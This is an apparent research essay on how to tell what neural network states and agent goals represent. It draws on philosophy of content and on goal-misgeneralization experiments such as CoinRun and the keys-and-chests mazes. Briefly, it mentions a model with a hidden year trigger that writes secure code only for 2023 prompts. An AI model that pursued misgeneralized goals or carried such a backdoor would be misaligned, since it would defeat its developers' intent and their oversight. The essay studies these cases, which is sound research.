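The red earthworm is an awkward case for this view. It tastes bad to toads and is not their prey, but it makes the cells fire and the toad hunt. If the toad's state has two contents, it represents the worm correctly as wormy and incorrectly as prey. So we can't say whether the toad made a mistake until we say which explanation we are giving. This may not satisfy someone who wants a theory of content to tell us when an animal is in error. The view also needs a limit on how many contents to allow. Artiga objects that if a state represents every candidate together, the dragonfly sees a black, nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing mosquito, which no scientist would say. Collier's requirement that each content have its own explanatory role is at least a start toward such a limit.

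Bergman thinks the frog's state has no single definite content, and compares this to vagueness. Specialists disagree about which answer a good theory should give for the frog, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that no answer is uniquely correct. Expert disagreement is usually weak evidence that a question has no answer, but it is stronger evidence here because the experts largely agree about what the frog does and why it benefits. Artiga objects that many unconscious states in human brains would then lack definite contents too, contrary to our best theories in cognitive science. Bergman argues that the problem need not extend to beliefs, because their role in inference narrows down what they are about.

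### Vehicle and content in a neural network

The word "feature" makes these disputes harder to follow because, as Williams and colleagues point out, AI researchers use it both for the vehicle, such as a direction in a network's activations, and for the content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a model has one dog feature or five features for different breeds. They may disagree about whether the network contains one signal or five. This is a question about vehicles, and they could investigate it by trying to change the supposed poodle signal without affecting the others. Or they may agree that there is one signal but disagree about whether it represents dogs in general.

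Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas from the philosophy of representation into tests for language models. One of her examples imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. Someone suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To evaluate this explanation, we need to know what it would be for the model to represent a word's part of speech, and to get it wrong. Harding proposes three criteria:

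- **Information.** The model's activity carries information about the property. A probe that predicts the part of speech on fresh sentences is evidence of this.
- **Use.** The model uses that information for its task. The experimenter removes the information, leaves the rest of the activity as unchanged as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse. Because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, the removal has to reduce it for every plausible probe, not just for one.
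- **Misrepresentation.** The activity could be wrong about an input. If an experimenter changes it so that the later layers read a noun as a verb, they should go on to treat the word as a verb, usually with worse results.

Information and Use do little to separate a narrow description from a broad one. Information that a photograph shows a dog is also information that it shows a pet, so removing information about dogs will probably damage information about pets. Harding discusses the general problem that the same activity can carry information about several properties, so an intervention aimed at one may disturb another.

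Misrepresentation is more helpful for deciding what a neuron represents. A neuron that fires at a cat is making an error if it represents dogs, but not if it represents pets. We can look at how later layers use the signal to find out which it represents. If the signal makes the model caption the cat as "dog", that is a reason to count the firing as an error. If it only contributes to the word "pet", the firing is correct. The answer depends on the task, which Harding deliberately leaves the researcher to specify.

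*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues against tying representation too closely to success. Someone who consistently holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map of Toronto. Yetman therefore requires only that the system use the information to produce robust behaviour, which persists through small changes in circumstances whether or not it succeeds. This condition still excludes many contents. A map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink, because the traveller does not use the map for anything to do with ink.

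Some researchers set a much lower standard for representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a common usage in machine learning in which a state represents anything it carries information about. By that standard, a single cell in the visual cortex can simultaneously represent an edge in an image, the boundary between two objects and a piece of texture. People who use "represent" this way have no reason to argue about which of the three is the real content.

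### What training can supply

A neural network has no biological ancestors, which matters if content depends on selection. Philosophers test this idea with Swampman, an exact copy of a human being created by lightning in a swamp. Swampman would behave like the original, but on the classical teleological theories its brain states would represent nothing, because they have no history. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's response that learning can provide the history. On this view, Swampman's states would gain content as it learned from its successes and failures, and a network's states can gain content in training.

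Training is in some ways a better record than evolution. Its objective is explicit, and Harding notes that this makes the function of an artificial system easier to specify than that of an animal. A developer who has kept the training data can also search it for cases that separate the candidate contents, whereas nobody can reconstruct a list of every insect that ancestral frogs ate. But a language model usually goes through several stages of training with different objectives, and people then use it for tasks that were not among those objectives.

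The earliest stage of training usually consists of predicting missing words. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) finds it hard to identify any function in this task that concerns the world beyond text. It discusses Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's suggestion that a model might acquire such functions from examples in its prompt. Harding reports that the two also see later training as a possible source.

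*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models' activity for words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" roughly matched the similarities between the colours themselves. The models may represent colours, or they may represent patterns in how people write about colours, which happen to have a similar structure. This resembles the choice between food and small, dark, moving things, since the network receives text that is about colours. Williams argues that the match alone proves nothing, because such matches are easy to find, but that a text-trained model could represent colours if it exploited the match to succeed at a suitable task.

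Training also cannot separate "dog" from "pet" if every pet in the training photographs was a dog. Martínez's result about peaches applies here too, with the training score in place of fitness. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) adds that a history of selection fixes a state's content only if the rest of the system already uses the state in an organised way. A researcher who knows the full training history must therefore still find out what the later layers do with the state.

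### Whether the grain is found or chosen

Martínez's own solution derives the content from the rival candidates. The properties of being small, dark and nutritious tend to occur together in the frog's world because flies have all three. On his view, the content is the natural kind that explains why they do, so the frog's state represents something like a fly. He acknowledges that this solution depends heavily on a theory of which kinds are real.

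Scientists choose a level of generality whenever they lump cases into one category or split a category in two. Jewellers, for example, sell jade as one kind of stone, but chemists distinguish two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. In 2009 work on mechanisms and natural kinds, the philosopher Carl Craver argued that people still have to make choices even if they lump cases that share an underlying mechanism and split those that don't. They must decide how similar two mechanisms have to be to count as the same, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

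Suppose the model that refuses requests about weapons and medicines uses the same early component for both kinds of refusal but different later ones. We could call this one mechanism with two branches or two mechanisms with a shared part. The experiments showed what the refusals share, but not how much they must share to count as one mechanism. The level of generality therefore depends partly on the network and partly on how we choose to describe it. The choice isn't arbitrary, because if two refusals had nothing in common inside the network, giving them one label would mislead anyone who tried to remove both by disabling one component.

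Williams and colleagues take a similar view of levels of explanation in general. A neuron's firing may be a single step in one explanation, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of channels in the cell, and neither level is more real. They suggest that feature splitting in sparse autoencoders looks like a defect partly because people assume that a network has one true set of features.

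### Is the dispute about facts?

A dispute over level is factual if the two sides would make different predictions about a case that only one of the descriptions covers. The predictions could differ about the state's activity, what the rest of the system does with the state, or what would happen if someone changed it. The dispute over "dog" and "pet" is factual in this sense, even if nobody can yet test the neuron with a cat.

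Sometimes two descriptions of an internal state fit all the same natural cases. Philosophers often assume, for example, that every animal with a heart also has kidneys. An artificial case could still separate the two in principle, because hearts and kidneys do different things, and an artificial input for a network is often easier to make than an artificial animal. But no triangle, even an artificial one, can have three sides without having three angles. If one researcher says that a unit detects three-sided shapes and another says that it detects three-angled shapes, no closed figure with straight sides can show which is right. A drawing with a gap in one side might, if they disagree about what the network measures.

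Even when the two sides agree on every prediction, they may disagree about when the state is in error, as they do about the pellet and the red flag. They should then say what they mean by an error. If they can agree on a standard, such as the model's score on a particular task, which description is right becomes a factual question again. If they prefer different standards, they are only choosing between vocabularies, and can use whichever suits their purpose. An engineer who wants to know what will set off a detector by mistake should describe what triggers it, while one who wants to know whether it is working properly should describe what the rest of the system depends on it to do.

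## Listing rival goals and finding cases that separate them

An experimenter can often settle a dispute about a video-game agent's goal by changing a level so that the rival descriptions predict different moves. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which began the experimental study of goal misgeneralization, used this method. Its agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts by trial and error and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. They typically practised on 100,000 different levels, which were varied enough to teach skills that carried over to new ones. But in each experiment the researchers kept some feature of the levels the same throughout training, then changed it in the test.

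### What training left open

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. An agent could therefore earn full reward by learning to reach the coin, to reach the wall or just to move right. In testing, the experimenters put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

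An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the experimenters measured how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed the coin less often when it was visible. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. The coin may have influenced the first agent somewhat, but it had almost no effect on the later ones.

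In the first maze task, which had a similar design, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" both fitted its training. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner, so that going to the corner didn't always lead to the cheese. These agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An agent may therefore have learned a rule that sometimes failed in training, so using the training data to shorten a list of rivals can remove the right one.

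In the second maze task, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random position. "Yellow line" is the narrow description, and "yellow object" and "line" are broader descriptions that include it. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in a sample of 102 runs, leaving out runs in which the red line blocked the way to it. This favours "yellow object" over "line", but it doesn't show whether the agent would have preferred a yellow line to a yellow gem, since the test mazes had no yellow line.

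The test also had a confound. The agent receives a shrunken copy of the screen, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking erased lines about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the preference for gems might therefore have come from agents that couldn't see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects so both were visible for the colour-channel experiments described earlier, and most of their agents still preferred the gem.

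In keys and chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The agent might have learned to open chests and fetch keys as needed, or to collect keys for their own sake. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of a run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

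### The rivals in CoinRun

Before running the agent, it helps to write down what it would do in each situation under each rival goal. The table below does this for CoinRun. The results in the last column come from Langosco and colleagues, except the invisible-coin result, which comes from Shah and colleagues.

| Situation | Goal is the coin | Goal is the right-hand wall | Goal is to move right | What the agents did |
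|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end wall, as in training | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Ran to the end |
| Visible coin elsewhere in the level | Goes to the coin | Runs past the coin to the wall | Runs past the coin to the end | Usually ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Invisible coin elsewhere in the level | Collects it less often than a visible coin | Collects it as often as a visible coin | Collects it as often as a visible coin | Collected it about as often as a visible coin |
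| End wall that the agent can pass through | Goes to the coin, wherever it is | Stops at the wall or comes back to it | Passes through and keeps going | Passed through all 114 times it reached the wall |

On the ordinary training level, an agent would behave the same way whether its goal was to get the coin, reach the wall at the end, or move right. When the coin is moved, the agent still runs to the end, which is strong evidence that the coin isn't its main goal. That result fits both of the other goals, though, and making the coin invisible leaves the same two. To choose between them, Langosco and colleagues had to build a wall that the agent could walk through.

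They found a different answer when they looked at the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward to expect, rather than the actor, which chooses the moves. In 950 images from CoinRun levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall and fell after it passed through. Someone who looked only at the critic would have concluded that the goal was the wall, so the claim that the CoinRun agent's goal is to move right should be understood as a claim about the actor.

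Even that claim has rivals. The agent always started at the left, so "get away from the starting point" predicts the same result as "move right" in every row. An experimenter could separate them by starting the agent at the right end with open ground to its left. Experimenters can find such rivals by asking what else has been the same in every level, including the test levels.

### Loss of skill or another goal

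An agent that misses the coin may simply have stopped playing well. In slides about the work, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with a CoinRun agent that fails after they change the contrast of its image. To distinguish this kind of failure from goal misgeneralization, their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, which is the sequence of situations and actions in one run:

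$$A(\tau)=\sum_R w_R\,P(\tau\mid R),\qquad D(\tau)=\sum_d v_d\,P(\tau\mid d).$$

The first formula, $A(\tau)$, treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward $R$. It averages the probability of the trajectory under each candidate reward, weighted by how plausible that reward was beforehand ($w_R$). The second, $D(\tau)$, treats the system as a device that follows a fixed rule $d$ for responding to what it observes, and averages over possible rules in the same way, with weights $v_d$. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test and $A(\tau) > D(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories there.

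Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be were millions of times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Other paths imitated a policy that had memorised one route and wandered at random when it started somewhere else. The device explanation fitted these better, and the method put the probability of an agent at about 7%. The method also attributed paths to the goal's new position to an agent, so the reward score is also needed to distinguish success from misgeneralization.

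This is a check on simple, artificial paths, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. In CoinRun they used a cruder measure of lost skill, the share of runs in which the agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition never specifies how low a reward has to be to count as low.

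Shah and colleagues give a wider definition that doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It requires that the system still be capable of the intended goal in the test situation. They provisionally take this to mean that a little further training or a change of prompt would make it perform the task well. If no small adjustment could get the CoinRun agent to collect a coin in mid-level, they would count the failure as a loss of skill, however efficiently the agent ran to the right. The extra condition matters for language models too, because Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues showed that training can drive accuracy to zero on questions a model still has the ability to answer (*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, 2026).

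The agent formula also gives a way to compare two goals on the list. By Bayes' rule, their odds after a run are

$$\frac{P(R_1\mid\tau)}{P(R_2\mid\tau)}=\frac{P(\tau\mid R_1)}{P(\tau\mid R_2)}\times\frac{w_{R_1}}{w_{R_2}}.$$

If two goals make the agent's moves equally probable, their likelihood ratio is 1 and observing those moves doesn't change the odds between them. A separating case is one where we expect the ratio to be far from 1. A goal that nobody listed starts with a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

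### New situations that separate nothing

A test can be quite unlike training and still fail to separate rival goals. Shah and colleagues show this with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They gave it a prompt with ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as $x + y - 3$ by asking the user for the value of each unknown. Every sample had two unknowns. The model could have learned either the rule "ask for whatever values are missing, then answer" or the rule "ask at least one question, then answer".

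The experimenters tested expressions with between zero and three unknowns. The samples had never included one or three unknowns, but Gopher generally asked the right questions in those cases and then answered. Under both rules, though, the model would ask at least one question there, so only an expression with no unknowns separates them. Gopher asked redundant questions about such expressions. Given $6 + 2$, it asked for the value of 6, although the prompt told it to give the answer when it knew all the values. An experimenter who tested only one and three unknowns would have reported that the model generalised correctly.

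The example also shows that goal misgeneralization doesn't require reinforcement learning or any change to the network, since Gopher picked up the pattern from its prompt.

### How many separating cases training needs

If training includes enough separating cases, the agent may learn the intended goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and placing it at random in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected it anywhere in the level.

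Later work showed that 2% is not a general threshold. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10% in three grid-based tasks. In two of them, a maze with cheese usually in the corner and a version of keys and chests, agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that failed still scored well on the wrong goal, so they had kept their skills.

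The same paper proves that a few separating levels may not be enough. Suppose the total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels separate the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each separating level and nothing on the others, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If 2% of the levels separate the goals, for example, the shortfall is at most 0.02. Training rarely finds the best policy. If it may stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at one that pursues the wrong goal. The proof shows only that this is possible. Which goal an agent learns also depends on what its network and training method make easy to learn.

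The paper also tested training methods that look for separating levels automatically. These methods keep the levels where the agent falls furthest below the best achievable reward and train on them more often. In the maze with cheese in the corner, they produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1% of the underlying levels were separating levels.

A researcher could use the same search to test a finished agent without first listing rival goals. If a normally skilled agent does far worse on a level than it could, that level is a good place to look for a goal nobody has thought of. However, the search will miss levels where two goals lead to different behaviour but earn the same reward. It also depends on knowing the best achievable reward. In keys and chests, one version estimated this from the highest reward ever achieved on each level, and its agents did worse than agents trained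 on randomly chosen levels.

### More than one goal at once

Elimination works best when one goal on the list is right and the others are wrong, but several may each be partly right. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent on a grid earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but each one destroys a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. After the early steps, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, so shields were useless.

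The agent might have learned to collect shields only when monsters were around, or to always prefer shields to apples. Its behaviour fell between the two. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, but it still collected some apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

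In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied agents in a simple environment where training left the goal open. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and it was often hard to explain why an agent chose one goal over another on a particular occasion. They suggest that subtle features of the environment may determine the choice. If so, no single goal on the list is right, and the correct description must specify which goal the agent pursues in which surroundings.

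The agent's 89% preference for the yellow gem could arise in at least two ways. The agent might have a weak attraction to red lines that occasionally leads it to choose the line instead, or it might follow a strict rule that depends on the layout of the maze. To find out which, an experimenter could keep the walls fixed and swap the two objects, or sort the runs by layout and check whether the exceptions cluster in certain layouts.

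*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* replaces the search for one goal with a score for every object. Its 108 main agents each learned to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, and most then went through a second stage of training with another object. The experimenters tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and fitted scores $s$ so that

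$$P(A \text{ before } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

For example, if the scores of two objects differ by 2, the agent should reach the higher-scoring one first about 88% of the time. The experimenters fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. So a mixture can be orderly enough to predict. This is compatible with Dorn and colleagues' finding, because the scores describe averages over many mazes and don't explain the choice in any one maze.

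The scores also affect which goals belong on the list. Shape usually mattered more than colour, so the earlier agent's preference for the yellow gem does not mean that such agents generally follow colour. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked, so a list based only on the most recent training would omit them. The experimenters trained each agent with a single random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that some of the preferences would change with a different seed.

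A language-model version of the experiment with keys had similarly mixed results. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid, presented as text, towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. "Collect keys" is clearly too strong a description of that behaviour.

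In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A model that ignored keys would take that route about half the time, so the preference is real but moderate. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs in this grid, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without the key. Arghal and colleagues treat the key as a goal-like distraction. But the instructions also explained what keys and doors were for, so the model may have picked up the key because the instructions made it seem useful. An experimenter could test this by stating in the instructions that the key does nothing.

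## How far existing evidence can favour the narrow or the broad description

A researcher can't always test a model in a situation where the narrow and broad descriptions predict different behaviour. The model may no longer be running, or the situation may be too dangerous to stage. The existing evidence may still favour one description, even though both fit it. Whether it does depends mostly on who or what selected the examples.

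### The size principle

Suppose a folder holds 100 photographs of pets, 20 of which show dogs. A friend thinks of a category, either "dogs" or "pets", and picks four photographs from it at random, putting each one back before the next draw. All four show dogs. This was certain if the category is "dogs", but if it is "pets", each draw had a one in five chance of showing a dog, so the chance of four in a row was 1 in 625. The photographs therefore favour "dogs" by 625 to 1, even though they fit both categories.

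The same reasoning works for any narrow extension $N$ inside a broad extension $B$. If $n$ examples come at random from the true extension and all of them lie in $N$, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(X\mid N)}{P(X\mid B)}=\frac{(1/|N|)^n}{(1/|B|)^n}=\left(\frac{|B|}{|N|}\right)^n=\left(\frac{100}{20}\right)^4=625.$$

This is the size principle. To use it, we multiply the ratio by our prior odds. If we had thought "pets" 25 times as likely as "dogs", the four photographs would leave "dogs" 25 times as likely as "pets". Two photographs would have made the two equally likely. But a single photograph of a cat would rule out "dogs", however many photographs of dogs had come before it.

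The size principle comes from models of how people learn concepts, which the cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths helped develop. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model of this kind for a game about numbers from 1 to 100. Given 2 and 8 as examples, the size principle favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of $(50/6)^2$, or about 69, because the range contains 50 even numbers and only six powers of two from 2 to 64. The model then predicts whether a new number belongs by averaging over all the rules, including the less likely ones, weighted by their probabilities. In the folder example, that would give a cat about a 4% chance of belonging to the category.

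On its own, the size principle favours absurdly narrow descriptions. "These four photographs" covers four cases and "dogs" covers 20, so the evidence favours the narrower description by $(20/4)^4$, or 625 to 1. "Dogs" is more probable overall only if the prior probability of the narrower description is more than 625 times lower.

### Who selected the examples

The four hundred dog photographs in the first neuron example can't be used in this way. The researcher chose them and would have chosen the same ones whatever the neuron tracked. Both "dog" and "pet" predict that the neuron fires at all of them, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If "pet" was 25 times as likely as "dog" before the test, it still is afterwards.

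Cognitive scientists call sampling strong when the examples are drawn from the concept itself, and weak when someone picks them without regard to the concept and then finds out whether they belong to it. A set of examples can mix the two. If only two of the four dogs were drawn from the friend's category and we picked the other two ourselves, the ratio is $5^2$, or 25, which leaves the odds even.

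People are only partly sensitive to this difference. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, though not consistently. Someone labelling a neuron may therefore infer too much or too little from a page of examples, so it helps to state how the examples were selected.

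A list of a unit's strongest activations comes close to strong sampling, because the unit's responses determine which inputs appear. Suppose one in five of the pets in a dataset is a dog, and the ten inputs that activate a neuron most strongly all show different dogs. If the neuron responded equally to every pet, the chance of this would be about one in ten million, so the list is strong evidence against an equal response. But a neuron that responds to every pet, and most strongly to dogs, would produce the same list, so the list is very weak evidence against that possibility.

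A random sample of all the inputs that activate the neuron fits the size principle better because it includes weak responses. Anyone with the dataset can do better still by looking up the neuron's responses to the cats.

Training data are usually weak evidence about what a model has learned. Developers choose the data before the model has learned anything, so the learned rule doesn't affect their choice. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour affects which situations it meets, but the designers still decide what the training environments contain. In CoinRun, for example, an observer could safely infer from the training levels that the designers had a rule for placing coins. But the levels would have been the same whether the agent learned to pursue the coin or to move right, so they favour neither goal.

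Training might still tend to produce narrow rules, as it would if networks learned according to the size principle. Such a tendency would be a reason to start with higher odds for the narrow description. Experimenters have to measure whether it exists, because the examples alone can't show it.

### Simplicity and vocabulary

When the likelihood ratio is 1, the evidence leaves the prior odds unchanged, and many people would give better prior odds to the simpler description. One way to measure simplicity is description length, the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces a given object. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) examines a method that gives a program of length $\ell$ a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Under this weighting, prior odds of 25 to 1 for "pets" mean that its description is about 4.6 bits shorter than that of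 "dogs". Each dog that the friend draws shifts the odds toward "dogs" by about 2.3 bits.

A preference for short descriptions can outweigh the size principle, which favours the bare list. Listing four photographs out of 100 takes about 22 bits. If "dogs" is one of 1,000 equally available words, naming it takes about 10 bits. It also makes the four examples 625 times less likely than the list does, which adds 9.3 bits. The total is 19.3 bits, so "dogs" is the better description. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the total rises to 22.6 bits, and the list is slightly better.

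The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic argument that simplicity depends on vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets it out with emeralds. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future time $t$, or blue and not examined before $t$. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" predicts that the first emerald examined after $t$ will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue.

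Goodman argued that "grue" is more complicated than "green" only for someone who starts with "green" and "blue", and so has to mention a time to define "grue". He defined a second word, "bleen", as blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to mention a time to define "green", as grue if examined before $t$ and bleen otherwise.

Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that are better entrenched, meaning those people have used more often to make predictions. This describes how people choose between such words but is a poor guide to networks, which don't share our history of using them. The agents that preferred yellow gems to red lines often relied on the green grid of their input, a property people have little use for. A model can also behave in a grue-like way because somebody trained it to. For the model with the hidden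 trigger, "writes secure code" is simpler than the correct description, which has to mention the year, and both fit its behaviour on every prompt dated 2023.

Defenders of description length reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the length of the shortest program can differ by at most a fixed amount, so predictors based on the two languages almost certainly come to agree as they observe more data. That amount can be very large, though, so agreement may take a long time. Neth adds that no computer can calculate these ideal predictions exactly, and that computable approximations do not always converge. The predictors also converge only on what comes next in the data they observe, so if nobody ever shows the neuron a cat, the data cannot show which predictor was right about cats.

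Even Solomonoff prediction, an idealised method, may not justify a preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that the method's apparent measure of simplicity is a specific assumption about the data, roughly that a computable process produces them.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Inferring a goal from behaviour raises a similar problem. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out what reward an agent pursues from what it does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that infinitely many rewards may fit an agent's behaviour in a single environment. A reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, because the agent has nothing to gain by acting differently. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also doesn't change which behaviour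 is best. Besides these harmless ambiguities, the same behaviour may be the best possible under two rewards that differ in substance.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a large family of rewards that produce the same behaviour. Take any bounded function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each situation, and change the reward $r$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ to

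$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')].$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. On average, the agent gets back at each step what it lost at the one before. These amounts cancel, leaving only the value of $\Phi$ at the start, which is the same whatever the agent does. So an agent that earns a reward only for the coin may behave exactly like one that also earns a little for each step towards the coin and loses a matching amount for each step back.

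More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards often fit equally well even with unlimited data, whether the data are demonstrations of behaviour or comparisons between two courses of action. It also analyses which later uses of the inferred reward the ambiguity affects.

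Observing an agent in different environments can help narrow down its reward, because rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment may produce different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh prove that if the agent acts optimally and its reward isn't constant, an experimenter who can freely choose what each action leads to needs only a small number of environments to recover the reward, except for its scale and an added constant. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, for a simple class of problems, observing two agents with the same reward but different discount rates can also determine the reward, except for an added constant.

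Even if we know an agent's goal, we may be unable to predict what it will do, because we may not know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to achieve the best average outcome. It has learned exactly what each treatment does for its usual patients. Its users now want it to treat patients whose blood pressure another drug keeps at a fixed level. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen, but they imply different best treatments for these patients.

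In this example, the evidence still limits the AI's estimate of the second treatment's advantage over the first to between −0.4 and 0.8. That range includes zero, so we can't rule out either choice. In general, Bellot and colleagues find that observers can more often rule out a choice when the new condition was already common in the data.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a distribution of possible rewards instead of choosing one. They took pairs of texts, one from a language model trained to be less toxic and one from the original model, and inferred how much weight the training had given to various features of the text. The distribution narrowed as they added pairs in successive rounds. This is a useful way to report uncertainty, but a narrower distribution doesn't always mean that the data can distinguish between two descriptions. If insults and swear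 words always occurred together, the pairs could reveal only their combined weight. The method's approximation treats the weights as independent, so the distribution for each one might narrow anyway.

### Goals and planning flaws

To infer a reward, we also have to assume something about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most methods assume the agent acts optimally, apart from some noise. People often don't act this way, and a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong reward.

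In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we can infer without such an assumption. They divide an agent into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour $\pi$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. For any reward, some planner produces exactly the behaviour we observed. The CoinRun agent may want to move right and be good at it. It may want the coin but have a flaw that makes it run past coins in the middle of a level. It may even want to move left and always choose the worst way of doing so. Watching the agent in more levels can't tell us which explanation is right, because for each of these rewards we can always choose a planner that produces the actions we see.

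Two results proved by Armstrong and Mindermann count against choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward. They hold for any programming language in which basic operations, such as changing a sign, are short. First, some absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible, such as a reward of zero combined with a planner that ignores rewards and follows $\pi$. Second, reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward gives a pair of almost the same length that produces the same behaviour, so simplicity gives us little reason to prefer any goal to its exact opposite.

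They also argue that the pair people would find sensible is considerably more complex than the simplest one, though this is a conjecture. They point out that human biases are intricate and that nobody has found a simple way to derive a person's goals from behaviour. One reply is that a sensible pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce very complex behaviour. An argument like theirs would also seem to show that simplicity can't help physicists find the laws of nature, since one could write the whole of history into the initial conditions and add laws that do nothing. The reply somewhat weakens the conjecture, but it doesn't affect the proof about reversed signs.

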